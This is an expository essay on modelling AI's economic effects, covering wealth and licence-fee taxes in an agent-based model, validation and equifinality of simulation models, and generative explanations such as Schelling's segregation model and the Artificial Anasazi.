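Wossnig attributes the five-point figure to Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, who used Norwegian tax records. But their published abstract gives a standard deviation of 22.1% for average returns on net worth, and a version from July 2019 gave 8.6%. The number five does appear in an earlier version, as the gap in percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of returns on assets. If returns were normally distributed, that gap would mean a standard deviation of only about two points.

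These figures measure different things, so they don't prove that 0.05 is wrong, but the choice strongly affects inequality. In Wossnig's runs, a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a Gini of 0.44, and 0.07 gives 0.75. The evidence for persistence is firmer. Fagereng and colleagues found that differences in returns last, partly because people differ in wealth and risk-taking, and partly because they differ in financial knowledge and business talent.

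### Taxing wealth and taxing income

The table shows the wealth Gini at the end of the runs, in the basic version without a separate AI sector.

| Policy | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|
| No government | 0.63 |
| 30% income tax and a universal basic income | 0.58 |
| Wealth tax of 1% a year | 0.19 |
| Wealth tax of 2% a year | 0.15 |
| Wealth tax of 5% a year | 0.17 |

A tax on a stock therefore reduces inequality far more than a tax on a flow. A flat wealth tax does this by wearing down old fortunes while people keep adding new savings from their wages. The tax alone doesn't change relative wealth, because someone with ten times as much as a neighbour still has ten times as much after both pay 2%. Over 600 periods, a 2% tax alone would reduce a fortune to about five millionths of its original size. A Gini of 0.15 is the result at the end of that process, and a government could not expect to reach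 it within a generation.

It also describes only what households own. The government collects part of the tax in shares and buys more with its surpluses, until it holds most of the capital stock. Households then share the rest fairly equally.

Wossnig allows for tax avoidance and for wealth moving abroad, and finds that neither changes the result much. The avoidance formula nearly guarantees a small effect. It multiplies taxable wealth by (1 − tax rate)^0.75, so a 2% tax loses only 1.5% of its base.

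The advantage of wealth taxes may have little to do with automation. *The Effects of Taxes on Wealth Inequality in Artificial Chemistry Models* (2020) simulates very simple economic exchanges between agents and also finds that an income tax does little to reduce inequality and a wealth tax is necessary. In both models, small differences compound into large fortunes, and an income tax leaves existing fortunes in place.

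### Robots, AI and the licence fee

A second version of the model splits production in two, with robots working alongside routine workers and AI computing alongside the more skilled half of the workforce. Anyone can build more robots, so competition drives the return on them down to a normal level. But a company that owns a leading AI model can charge more than its costs, and economists call the excess a rent. Wossnig sets this rent at a quarter of the value that the AI sector and its workers add, or about 13% of national output.

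Suppose the owner is American and the customer British. The British business pays the rent as a licence fee and deducts it from its taxable profit. Competition has removed most other profit, so corporate tax raises almost nothing. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a similar argument in its literature review, that governments need levies on activity or on the rent itself because companies can shift profits and intellectual property out of reach of corporate tax.

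A tax at source is collected in the customer's country before the money leaves. Wossnig compares two such taxes with a robot tax. The table shows averages across five runs per policy from period 250 onwards, except for foreign ownership, which is measured at the end of the runs.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital stock | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% | 0.54 |
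| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% | 0.54 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% | 0.54 |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% | 0.51 |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots can't work in Britain from abroad, but it doesn't tax the rent. The tax on the licence fee takes 30% of it directly. The levy on AI revenue is less targeted at rent than Wossnig's description suggests. To raise 3.7% of output at a 10% rate, it must apply to AI revenue equal to 37% of output, nearly three times the rent. About two-thirds of the money therefore comes from AI income that isn't rent, such as income that covers the cost of computers.

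Wossnig argues against taxing tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies often charge, but the model does not include tokens, so the simulation does not test this argument. Companies decide how their software divides text into tokens, and the price of a token has been falling so fast that a fixed charge per token would soon be far too high. A token tax on a country's own AI companies would also miss foreign ones. A tax on the tokens that residents use would reach foreign companies and could collect some of the rent, so the problems with using tokens as the unit of taxation are a stronger objection than the location of the companies.

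Owners may avoid levies at source by booking British sales through a low-tax country, but not by moving the servers abroad, because the tax depends on where the customer is. When Wossnig makes it easier to book sales abroad, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. Governments may also face retaliation, since the United States has threatened tariffs over such taxes and Canada has repealed its own.

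Competition could achieve part of the same goal without a tax. If free AI models drive prices down to costs, the rent disappears and foreign ownership falls towards zero, but the government has nothing left to tax.

### A country that owns the AI

In a country like the United States, the rent goes to residents, so ownership does not move abroad. Inequality at home is higher, with a wealth Gini of about 0.60 instead of 0.54, because the national figures include the people who collect the rent. A wealth tax can reach them, and Wossnig recommends ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains there.

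In this version, a 5% wealth tax lowers the Gini only to about 0.54, the level in the foreign-owned case. In the basic version, the same rate lowered it to 0.17. The policy advice is about an economy with an AI rent, so readers can't assume the fall to 0.15 would happen there.

The model probably also understates the inequality that AI creates within the country. It divides the rent among households in proportion to all the shares they own, which is why the richest 1% hold about 17% of wealth whether the owner is domestic or foreign. In reality, founders and early investors own large stakes in AI companies, and many other shareholders own no part of them.

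### What the assumptions decide

The most striking result, foreign ownership of 69%, comes largely from the accounting. The main version has no trade in goods, so foreigners can use the rent they receive only to acquire British assets. If they spend all of it on British goods, they end up owning none of the capital stock, and British output is about 25% to 30% lower than in the main version because less money goes into investment. Wossnig considers an even split between the two uses plausible.

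The model always prices shares at book value, the cost of the machines behind them. The government can therefore collect shares for centuries without pushing down their price, which makes the wealth tax look smoother than a real one would be. Total wealth must also equal the capital stock, so the model assigns no value to its most important asset, the right to collect the AI rent. Wossnig separately estimates the value of this right at 2.2 years of national output. Including it raises the foreign share from 69% to 75%.

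The rent is a guess about a mature industry, since leading AI companies were still losing money when Wossnig wrote. Changing the markup from 10% to 40% didn't change which taxes worked best, which is reassuring but not surprising, because the model's rules already specify which taxes apply to the licence fee. The amounts depend much more on the markup. If the owner's pricing power grows with automation, the rent reaches about a quarter of output and foreign ownership reaches 82%.

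Most experiments used 10 to 12 random seeds, which is enough here. In a check with 16 seeds, foreign ownership varied by at most 0.2 percentage points. The variation is small because chance affects individual households, and the effects mostly cancel out across 2,000 of them.

Output also always equals what the economy can produce. When AI replaces workers, the firm still sells everything it makes, so the slump in the Australian model can't occur. Wossnig adds unemployment afterwards by dividing the same total wages among fewer people.

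### When spending determines output

Carvalho and Di Guilmi (2014), in *Income inequality and macroeconomic instability*, assume the opposite, that firms produce only what people buy. They extended their model in 2020 to include labour-saving technology, and Wossnig considers that version the closest earlier agent-based work. It models inequality in wages and debt, not in the ownership of machines.

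In the 2014 version, workers try to keep up with the typical worker:

spending = (1 − s) × wage + m × (median wage − wage) + part of net savings

Here s is the share of wages that people save, and m measures how much they imitate others. With invented values of 10% for s, 0.2 for m and £100 for the median wage, someone who earns £50 and has no savings spends £45 + £10 = £55 and borrows £5. Borrowing supports sales at first, but the debt reduces spending later.

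With automation added, the 2020 simulations showed that technological unemployment can destabilise the economy, and that a larger profit share worsens the damage from inequality. In Wossnig's model, a larger profit share helps the economy grow, because owners save more of their income than workers do and all saving becomes investment. When new kinds of work raise labour's share, long-run output falls slightly. Carvalho and Di Guilmi found in 2014 that higher minimum wages and smaller wage gaps increase demand and can make household debt more sustainable.

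Leaving out government, the disagreement comes down to how the two models use one identity:

- Wossnig: investment = output − consumption
- Carvalho and Di Guilmi: output = consumption + investment

If households spend £10 less, the firm in Wossnig's model invests £10 more. In the other model, lost sales lead to lost wages, as in the Australian study, so output falls by more than £10. Both sets of accounts balance, so stock-flow consistency can't show which model is right.

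The answer may depend on the time scale. Firms rarely build more capacity right after their sales drop, but over decades a country's saving can affect how much capital it has. Wossnig's model is therefore better suited to the distant end state than to the transition. Its households can't go into debt, so it can't show whether a debt crisis would interrupt the transition. Carvalho and Di Guilmi's 2014 model can't show workers gaining a stake in the machines, because it allows only managers to own shares.

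## Testing the models: calibration, validation and equifinality

A model whose accounts balance can still be wrong about what matters most. Modellers need to answer four questions separately: does the code do what they intended, do the parameters match data, does the model predict data that nobody used to build it, and is its structure (the causes and effects in its equations or rules) right?

### From the code to the structure

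Wossnig's check that all bank deposits add up to zero is a test of the code. For language-model agents, the equivalent test also covers whether the agent can follow the rules, as in the audit by Pham and colleagues. Where an equation has an exact solution, modellers can also compare the computer's answer with it. This comparison showed that one-year steps in Bass's equation give too few adopters. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, call this bench-marking. They point out that such a comparison shows nothing about the real world, and that people mostly run simulations when they have no exact solution to compare with.

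Calibration, the choice of parameters that match data, can succeed even when the equation is wrong. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, gives an example from DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that Nordhaus, the critic of World3, developed in the early 1990s. DICE calculates how far carbon dioxide in the air exceeds its pre-industrial level:

excess this year = 0.64 × emissions + 0.9917 × excess last year

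Nordhaus's DICE model assumed that a fraction of 0.64 of carbon emissions enters the atmosphere, which he estimated statistically from annual data. If the world emitted 100 tonnes, the model removed 36 immediately and left only about 24 in the air after 120 years. It didn't track the other 76, so it violated conservation of matter. Real forests and oceans fill up and return some of the carbon they absorb. According to Sterman, correcting the error increases the warming that a given amount of emissions causes, which weakens the model's case for low carbon taxes. Nordhaus's later model, RICE, does conserve carbon.

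A system dynamics model is a set of claims about causes, so a critic can refute it by showing that one equation conflicts with a known cause and effect, even if the output matches the data. Barlas therefore tests structure before output in *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (1994), and keeps the emphasis on structure in *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), the field's standard reference on testing.

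The earliest tests in this scheme need no simulation. The modeller compares each equation and parameter with what people know about the real system, checks that the units agree, and works out what each equation gives for extreme inputs. Several flaws in the models described so far are of the kind these tests look for. The recalibrated World3 had more workers than people of working age, and RAND calculated the upper limit of a parameter as a speed but used it as a growth rate.

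The modeller then runs the whole model under conditions so extreme that people can be fairly sure what would happen. If households stopped buying anything, investment would boom in Wossnig's model, while output would collapse in Carvalho and Di Guilmi's. For the first few years, a collapse is far more believable.

Barlas defines validation as building confidence that a model is useful for its purpose, and argues that no test makes sense without a purpose. By that standard, the boom is a serious fault in a model of the transition, but a less serious one in a model of the distant end state.

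Barlas compares a model's output with history only after these tests, looking for patterns such as trends, the length of cycles and the timing of peaks instead of exact values. No standard statistical test works for a single boom and bust, so the modeller has to compare features such as the height of the peak. Significance tests are also a poor guide, because they assume that the model and reality agree unless there is enough evidence against this. A bad model therefore passes when there is too little data to show that it is wrong.

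Testing structure is harder than measuring fit, and modellers do less of it. Barlas and Korhan (2000), in *Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation*, report that most technical research on validation deals only with output. Sterman adds that results usually depend less on parameter values than on what a model leaves out, how it groups things and how it represents decisions, but that modellers rarely check this. In the simple calculation of lost wages and spending, for example, adding government transfers turned a runaway slump into a limited one, although every other number stayed the same.

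### Why a good match is not proof

Verifying a model, in the strict sense, means showing that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argue that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can interfere. Their examples are models of groundwater and rock chemistry, but they expect the same to hold for many economic models. Nobody knows all the inputs to these models, and every measurement depends on further assumptions.

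If a prediction fails, the fault may therefore lie in the main idea or in one of these assumptions. If it succeeds, a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors may have cancelled out, as the errors in World3's birth and death rates did. For example, young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, as it would if AI were displacing workers, but the fall has other possible causes.

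Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only by degrees. They would judge a model's performance against the data, other models and experts' expectations. Their logical argument applies to every scientific theory, so it is no reason to distrust simulations in particular, but their evidence about how modellers work is more damaging.

Hydrologists often run a holdout test, in which they divide their data in two, calibrate a model on the first part and test it on the second. The model usually fits the second part poorly, so they adjust it again. The second part then becomes calibration data too, and no data are left to test the final version.

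Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked the predictions of groundwater models years later and found that none were accurate. Such failures typically happen because the model's basic picture of the system is wrong or because conditions change unexpectedly. Several of the modelling teams had calibrated their models on records too short to cover the range of possible conditions. AI modellers face the same problem, because large-scale investment in AI is only a few years old.

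Chance makes agent-based models harder to validate. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, point out that the world has had only one history, and nobody knows whether it was typical. If a model produces something like the actual history in 5% of its runs, the model may be wrong, or events may have taken an unlikely course. They want modellers to at least show how results change with the parameters, starting conditions and random numbers. The paper also found that economists using agent-based models mostly reproduced past data and less often tried to predict new data. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, reported substantial advances in validation methods.

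### Two models with the same history

Equifinality can come from different causes as well as different parameters, and a small example shows why this matters for policy. Let C be AI capability, which starts at 1. In model A, capability feeds its own growth, because better AI helps to build its successor:

dC/dt = 0.7C

In model B, capability depends on outside investment, I, which also starts at 1 and grows at 0.7 a year whatever AI can do:

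dC/dt = 0.7I, where I = e^(0.7t)

Both models give C = e^(0.7t), so capability doubles about once a year and reaches 33 after five years. At that point a government considers either restricting the use of AI in AI research, which would halve the feedback in model A, or freezing outside investment at its current level. The table shows capability in year 10.

| Policy from year 5 | Model A | Model B |
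|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,097 | 1,097 |
| Halve the feedback | 191 | 1,097 |
| Freeze outside investment | 1,097 | 149 |

Each policy works in one model and does nothing in the other, and data from the first five years can't show which model is right. More precise measurements of capability wouldn't help, because both models produce the same capability history over those years. A holdout test wouldn't help either, because if the government fitted both models to the first three years, both would predict the next two perfectly.

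Real AI development probably involves both causes, which makes matters worse. A mixed model has the equation

dC/dt = aC + bI

Any a and b that add up to 0.7 produce the same history, so we can estimate their sum from the data but not their individual values. Halving the feedback gives a capability of 191 if a is 0.7, about 758 if a and b are equal, and 1,097 if a is zero.

Economists have faced this problem for decades. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 model, in which firms search for better techniques by trial and error, reproduces the paths of output, capital, labour and wages. Windrum and colleagues note that conventional growth models reproduce the same paths while assuming that firms behave quite differently. They also discuss a model of the computer industry based on the history of IBM. Even a perfect match with that history could not show whether the market for personal computers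 would have developed much the same way without IBM.

### Matching several patterns

In 2005 the ecologist Volker Grimm and his colleagues recommended testing agent-based models against several patterns at once, since a wrong model is less likely to match them all. A 2021 review, *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, argues that using this method more explicitly could make the structure of models more realistic.

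In the example, the government could look at investment as well as capability. If outside investment had stayed flat while capability grew rapidly, model B would be wrong. But if both had grown at 0.7 a year, the data would fit both models, because model A puts no constraint on investment. The real figures for AI companies' revenue and chips are closer to the second case.

Whether the patterns a model matches are independent matters more than how many it matches. If a wrong model has an even chance of matching each of ten independent patterns, it will match all ten about once in a thousand tries. But if all ten follow from the same steady growth, matching them is little better evidence than matching one. The Keynes–Schumpeter model reproduces more than thirty stylised facts, but these do not amount to thirty separate tests. Very general facts are also easy to match. Windrum and colleagues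 say, for example, that many different processes could produce the skewed distribution of firm sizes.

They recommend checking the agents' behaviour too, for example through laboratory experiments. Such a check would have shown that GPT-5.4-nano responded to different things than people did in the race game, even though it took risks about as often.

### Estimating probabilities from simulations

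Bayesian estimation gives each possible set of parameters a starting probability and then uses data to revise it. For most simulations, nobody can write down a formula for how likely the data are under each set. The computer can instead draw parameters at random, run the model and keep the draws whose output comes close to the data. Parameter values that appear often among the kept draws get a high probability. Newer methods train a neural network on simulated runs to estimate these probabilities with less computing.

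Windrum and colleagues describe an early calibration method for agent-based models, by Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner. Researchers start with wide ranges for parameters that nobody has measured, and weight each set of parameter values by how often its runs are compatible with the observed history. They then look for what the surviving models have in common, sometimes with help from historians.

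Applied to the mixed model, this procedure would soon show that a and b add up to about 0.7. But if the government started out thinking that every value of a from 0 to 0.7 was equally likely, it would have no reason to change its mind. Its estimate for halving the feedback would be a range from 191 to 1,097. That range is more useful than a single best fit, which would hide the uncertainty, but it doesn't resolve it. When there are no data to narrow the ranges, as for several of RAND's parameters, the results depend entirely on what the modeller chose at the start.

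The method also compares only models that someone has thought of. If none of them is close to the truth, the one with the highest probability can still be badly wrong. A demand for data can also make models worse if modellers respond by leaving out whatever they cannot measure. Sterman quotes Forrester's reply that leaving out a variable amounts to giving it zero effect, probably the only value known to be wrong. Sterman is just as critical of modellers who say they want only insight and so never compare their models with data.

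### Interventions and natural experiments

Models A and B produce different results as soon as one cause changes and the other does not. Barlas includes a test based on such changes among the tests of structure. If a real system has changed, the modeller makes the same change in the model and checks whether the model behaves as the real system did.

Suppose a financial crisis stops outside investment from growing in year 5. One year later, capability is 67 in model A and 56 in model B, a gap of only 16% that a rough measure of capability could miss. After two years the figures are 134 and 79, which should be easy to tell apart. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were probably too short to reveal how strongly AI research reinforces itself.

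A crisis rarely changes only one thing. Researchers may lose their jobs while customers cut their orders, and both could slow progress in model A too. If only one American state limited the use of AI in research, comparing companies across states would help, but companies might move their work or copy discoveries made elsewhere.

Even a clean experiment measures an effect at only one time and place. *When thinking about causal inference mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that an effect is rarely useful without a model of its mechanism, partly because people nearly always want to apply it to other cases. For example, a funding crisis in 2027 might show that AI was contributing little to its own development at the time. Depending on the mechanism, that might or might not still be true once AI did most of the research.

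### Comparing a model with a simple forecast

A model should also do better than a simple extrapolation. World population was about 3.02 billion in 1960, 3.70 billion in 1970 and 6.15 billion in 2000. Someone in 1970 who assumed that it would keep growing by the same percentage each decade would have predicted 6.80 billion for 2000, about 11% too high. Assuming the same number of additional people each decade would have given 5.74 billion, about 7% too low.

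World3's standard run was more accurate than both simple forecasts. It was almost exactly right, partly because errors cancelled out. But both simple forecasts were also within the 20% margin that Turner allowed for World3, so staying within that margin was no evidence that the feedback loops added anything.

Even a comparison with a stronger baseline, such as the VAR in the Austrian study, tests only how well a model forecasts. In the two-model example, a curve growing at 0.7 a year would forecast as well as either model, but the government couldn't use it to predict what either policy would do.

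### What would count against each model

A test is most convincing when the modellers say beforehand what result would count against their model, and few of the modellers discussed here have done so. The table therefore pairs each model with an observation that would undermine an assumption its main result depends on. A single observation would rarely be decisive, because a defender could blame some other assumption, but repeated ones should lower confidence in the result. Many of these observations could come within a few years, long before a forecast for 2050 can be checked.

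| Model | Data used | Out-of-sample test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World3 | History up to 1970 | Passed in part for growth; none for collapse | Extraction stays cheap in regions that have used up most of a resource |
| GATE | Estimates of separate parameters | None reported | AI does 30% of tasks, but world growth stays near 3% |
| Roman and Bertolotti's booms and busts | Illustrative values | None reported | Investment in AI peaks before sales do |
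| Cunningham and colleagues' research loop | Test scores, efficiency trends, staff surveys | None reported | Progress keeps speeding up with no extra researchers or chips |
| RAND's two economies | Smartphone adoption and construction times; assumed ranges for the rest | None reported | Rivals catch up even though the leader's AI does most of its research |
| Occhipinti and colleagues' Australia | Inputs for the Australian economy | None yet for the 2050 results | Restaurants and hairdressers keep hiring in cities where AI has cut other jobs |
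| Moosavihaghighi's United States | American data since 2000 | None reported | Firms buy more AI when their sales fall |
| Petillo and colleagues' pause model | Research on individual links | None reported | Faster reporting of incidents does not bring faster regulation |
| EleutherAI's oversight model | Audits and expert judgement | One prediction about newer audits, with some support | Better audits stop finding more misbehaviour |
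| Han and colleagues' race | Illustrative values | An experiment contradicted the expected effect of risk but did not test imitation | Developers do not copy rivals whose shortcuts paid off |
| Hu and colleagues' Chinese workers | Official statistics on jobs and wages | None reported | Most real workers turn down subsidised training |
| Dosi and colleagues' Keynes–Schumpeter model | Stylised facts | None reported | New products need less labour than the ones they replace |
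| Bertani and colleagues' Eurace | Known features of the software industry | None reported | Digital firms create as many jobs as their products eliminate |
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' job network | Job changes from 2010 to 2017; estimates of automation risk | None reported | Equally exposed occupations suffer equally, however easily their workers can move |
| Poledna and colleagues' Austria | National accounts, census and business data | Forecasts about as good as standard tools | A VAR forecasts better after a sudden change in one industry |
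| Wossnig's model of ownership | Norwegian data on returns; assumed values for AI | None reported | Competition drives the price of leading AI models down to their cost |

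## When reproducing a pattern by simulation explains it

Few of these models have passed a forecasting test, but a model that can't forecast may still explain something. Epstein's *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999) made the best-known case for explaining social patterns by simulation. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He argues that to explain how a pattern arose, researchers must show how separate agents, each reacting to local conditions, could have produced it. He calls this approach generative.

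### Necessary but not sufficient

The motto covers only how patterns form, not why they last. A proof that nobody would gain by leaving an arrangement explains why people stay in it, but not how they got there. Epstein, Axtell and Young modelled agents who repeatedly bargain over how to divide something. They proved that with a small amount of random error, equal division is the most likely state in the long run. But the time a population takes to get there from an unequal state grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Epstein calls the wait immense for 100 agents with a memory length of ten. So the theorem, though correct, couldn't explain how a real society came to divide things equally within a few centuries.

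Epstein considers rules that generate a pattern only a "candidate explanation" of it, and perhaps a weak one. He gives the example of a short set of equations that draws a lifelike fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how real ferns grow. If two sets of rules generate a social pattern equally well, he wants researchers to test which one describes people better, perhaps in a psychology laboratory.

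An explanation of how a pattern emerges doesn't always seem to need simulated agents. Bass's equation has no separate agents, yet it shows year by year how an S-shaped adoption curve forms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced the individual workers in their model with equations and got nearly the same unemployment. An explanation does need to account for the steps that lead to the pattern, but it needs separate agents only when the outcome depends on chance, on differences between people or on who meets whom.

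### What Schelling's neighbourhoods explain

Suppose that two groups of equal size share a large board, that each person has eight neighbours, and that people move if fewer than three of the eight belong to their own group. On a chequerboard, everyone away from the edges has four neighbours from each group, so nobody there wants to move. If people instead settle at random, the chance of having fewer than three neighbours from one's own group is

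(1 + 8 + 28) / 256 ≈ 14%

About one person in seven therefore wants to leave at the start. When one of them moves somewhere with more of their own group, their former neighbours from that group lose a similar neighbour, and some of them want to leave too. Nobody moves because an area has become too uniform, so little pushes the groups back together.

Schelling's result means we can't infer from a sharply divided city that its residents wanted to live apart. Epstein concludes more generally that even perfect knowledge of how individuals decide doesn't always let us predict what they will produce together.

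The model can't show why any actual city is divided by group, because landlords who reject tenants, banks that refuse loans, differences in income and strong prejudice could all produce a similar map. The cause matters for policy, since stricter laws against discrimination by landlords would change little in a city divided only by mild preferences. To identify the cause, researchers would need records of refused tenants and borrowers, surveys of which neighbours people accept, and data on who moved and when. If Schelling's process were operating, people would become more likely to leave as their own group's share of the neighbourhood fell, even when rents and incomes stayed the same. The share at which they left would show whether their preferences were mild.

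### The Artificial Anasazi

Researchers could compare simulated households with the actual history of Long House Valley, in north-eastern Arizona. Ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, whom archaeologists used to call the Anasazi, farmed maize there until they abandoned the valley around 1300. Researchers used tree rings, sediments and pollen to reconstruct how much maize each hectare could have produced each year, and the remains of houses show roughly how many families lived where.

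*Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) simulates the valley from the year 800. Each household has five people and needs 800 kg of maize a year. If a household's stored grain and expected harvest fall short of that, it looks for the nearest free plot that could feed it and settles close by. If it finds none, it leaves the valley. New households form when daughters marry.

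An earlier version had produced far too many people, and attempts to fix this by changing the households' characteristics made the population collapse too early. Axtell and colleagues let households differ in how long they lived and how readily they split, and adjusted eight parameters to bring the simulated number of households closer to the archaeological estimate. They measured the gap as

gap = (sum over all years of |simulated − actual|^p)^(1/p)

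When p is 1, a year with a gap of 20 households counts twice as much as a year with a gap of 10. When p is 2, large gaps count for more, and as p approaches infinity, only the year with the largest gap counts. All three measures led to similar settings, with average harvests at about 60% of their original level.

The best run followed the main rises and falls in population, though its population was too low for the first 200 years and too high just after 1100. It also reproduced the gradual movement of settlement northwards, but it did not empty the valley. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which grades how plausible a simulation is as an explanation, credits the model with reproducing the abandonment. However, Axtell and colleagues found that the land could still have supported a reduced but substantial population.

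They took this failure as a clue that social forces pulled or pushed the last families away. That is reasonable, and more interesting than a perfect fit would have been, but it depends on harvest settings that they had adjusted to match the population. They also recognised that hunger and disease together might have killed more people than their model allowed.

### How much the households contribute

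Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler one. The simpler model assumes that the number of households in the valley each year equals its carrying capacity, which is the number of plots that can feed a household that year. Janssen found that the fit depended on the two parameters that adjust carrying capacity, the average harvest and how much harvests vary. The households' behaviour brought "only a modest improvement".

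The yields listed in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* show why those two parameters matter so much. The table below gives the share of northern valley plots that could produce 800 kg, assuming soil quality is normally distributed across plots with the spread shown.

| Version | Average harvest | Spread | Driest years | Normal years | Wettest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 1.00 | 0.1 | under 1% | 60% | almost 100% |
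| Axtell and colleagues' best fit | 0.60 | 0.4 | under 1% | 6% | 35% |
| Janssen's best fit | 0.56 | 0.4 | under 1% | 3% | 28% |

Lowering the average harvest makes most plots too poor to farm, while widening the spread of harvests leaves a few unusually good ones. The number of households the land can feed then rises and falls with the weather before any household makes a decision.

The household rules add delay, because families can live on stored grain for a while and can't multiply quickly. They also place each family on the map, which a count of usable plots doesn't do. But a good match with the population curve is weak evidence for these specific rules. Axtell and colleagues called differences between households crucial to the model's accuracy, but they had changed the harvest settings at the same time. Janssen's calibrated version gives every household the same maximum age and still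 needs nearly the same harvest settings.

Janssen's result is consistent with an environmental explanation of the valley's history. If almost any sensible household would have followed the food supply, the food supply explains most of the rise and fall. Something similar may be true of other simulated societies. An agent-based model of the ancient Aksum civilisation uses about twenty interacting rules, and *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (2026) offers three logistic equations to reproduce the simulated population's growth, oscillation and eventual stability.

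### The objection that such explanations are only possible ones

Axtell and colleagues wrote that their account "goes a long way toward explaining" the valley's history. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff disagreed in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009). He contrasted their model with a simulated car crash, which can explain why a windscreen broke because engineers have measured the car and tested the laws of motion. Nobody can observe the valley's inhabitants, and studies of later farming societies are an uncertain guide because those societies differ widely in how much they share and cooperate. The model also assumes that people followed the same rules while settling an empty valley, crowding it and fleeing it.

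Grüne-Yanoff argues that laboratory experiments wouldn't solve the problem. To confirm the rules, researchers would have to test people in every relevant social environment, and by then they would no longer need the simulation. But they could still need it. As Schelling's model illustrates, experiments could show how individuals respond to different neighbours without showing what happens when thousands of them respond to one another.

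His objection to candidate explanations is harder to answer. Researchers with two or three possible histories would be close to an explanation, but with thousands they would still have nearly all the work to do. As evidence that other rules fit equally well, he cites a version that simulates individuals instead of households, but Axtell and colleagues had only proposed that version. Janssen's comparison is much better evidence, because it shows that a model with no household decisions fits almost as well.

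Grüne-Yanoff argues that simulations can still give a possible functional explanation, which identifies a function that some part of the system must perform but not the part that performs it. His example is an early climate model that became unstable after about four simulated weeks. Its builders stabilised it by assuming that the air's kinetic energy is conserved, although they knew that friction turns some of it into heat. This false assumption still showed that something in the real atmosphere must dampen the instability. In the Anasazi simulations, the missing function was to draw the last households out of the valley. No one had built a version that did this, so he concluded that the simulations did not give even a possible functional explanation. A rule that departing families pull others after them would perform this function, but it would come close to restating what it was supposed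 to explain.

### Credible worlds and robust results

One reply is that researchers can narrow the candidates by asking a more specific question. Someone who asks why the population fell instead of staying level needs only the causes that make the difference. Grüne-Yanoff considers this approach but says the modellers had no such contrast in mind. Epstein's 1999 article suggests they did, because in it he asks whether environmental factors alone could account for the disappearance or whether clan relations, conflict, disease or property rights also played a part. For that question, many of the thousands of parameter settings are variations on the same answer.

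In 2000, the economist Robert Sugden defended simple models by describing them as credible worlds. People who study several real cities often draw conclusions about others they haven't seen. Sugden argued that they can reason the same way from imaginary cities, provided that these could be real given what we know about how the world works. Schelling's cities are persuasive for this reason, even though they are laid out on a chessboard. But credibility can mislead. Marriages and grain stores make the simulated valley seem more believable than a count of usable plots, but they contributed little to the fit.

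Casini and Dardashti (2016), in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, propose that a simple model explains a pattern when exploring its assumptions shows which factor makes the result robust. Janssen explored the valley model this way and found that replacing the households with a count of usable plots changed the fit only a little, while the harvest settings mattered a great deal. Researchers then need evidence that the important factor was present in the real world. The environmental part of the explanation is much better supported than the behavioural part, because tree rings provide some evidence of the valley's weather, but little comparable evidence exists for how its families decided to move.

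### Uses that need no forecast

*Inverse Generative Social Science*, a later paper in the same tradition, warns against confusing explanation with prediction. In "Why Model?" (2008), Epstein listed sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model. He pointed out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone predict when the next one will strike. Some of these other uses require far less evidence than a forecast, but all require some.

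One working example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Schelling's model refutes the claim that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice. Similarly, a standard result in economics is that trade among people with fixed tastes leads to equilibrium prices, but when Epstein and Axtell let the traders in Sugarscape influence one another's tastes, the markets stayed far from equilibrium. The code has to be correct and the assumptions possible, but the assumptions don't have to describe any particular society, so such an example can't show how often the outcome occurs.

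To show that a threshold could exist, modellers need evidence for the feedback or incentives that create it. They need much more evidence to locate it. For example, a government that wanted to use the risk thresholds in Han's race model would first have to measure the risk of a setback on the model's scale, then check that developers behave differently above and below the thresholds.

Finding a model's hidden assumptions doesn't require data about outcomes, but outsiders need the code. Janssen had the code and noticed that the program runs in yearly steps, although in the published description households eat their grain month by month. Petillo and colleagues valued their pause model mainly because they had to spell out their assumptions to build it. Checking whether an assumption is true does require data.

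The main purpose of exploratory modelling is to compare policies across many possible worlds. The modeller runs many versions of a model, each with different assumptions, and looks for conclusions that hold in most or all of them. Steven Bankes, who set out the approach at RAND in 1993, contrasted it with putting everything known about a system into one model and treating that model as a substitute for the system.

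The earlier example of two models with the same history shows how this can help. Without a policy, AI capability reached 1,097 in year 10 whatever the mix of self-improvement and outside investment. The table gives the result for three mixes when a government acts in year 5.

| Policy | All self-improvement | Half and half | All investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the feedback | 191 | 758 | 1,097 |
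| Freeze outside investment | 1,097 | 348 | 149 |
| Do both | 191 | 172 | 149 |

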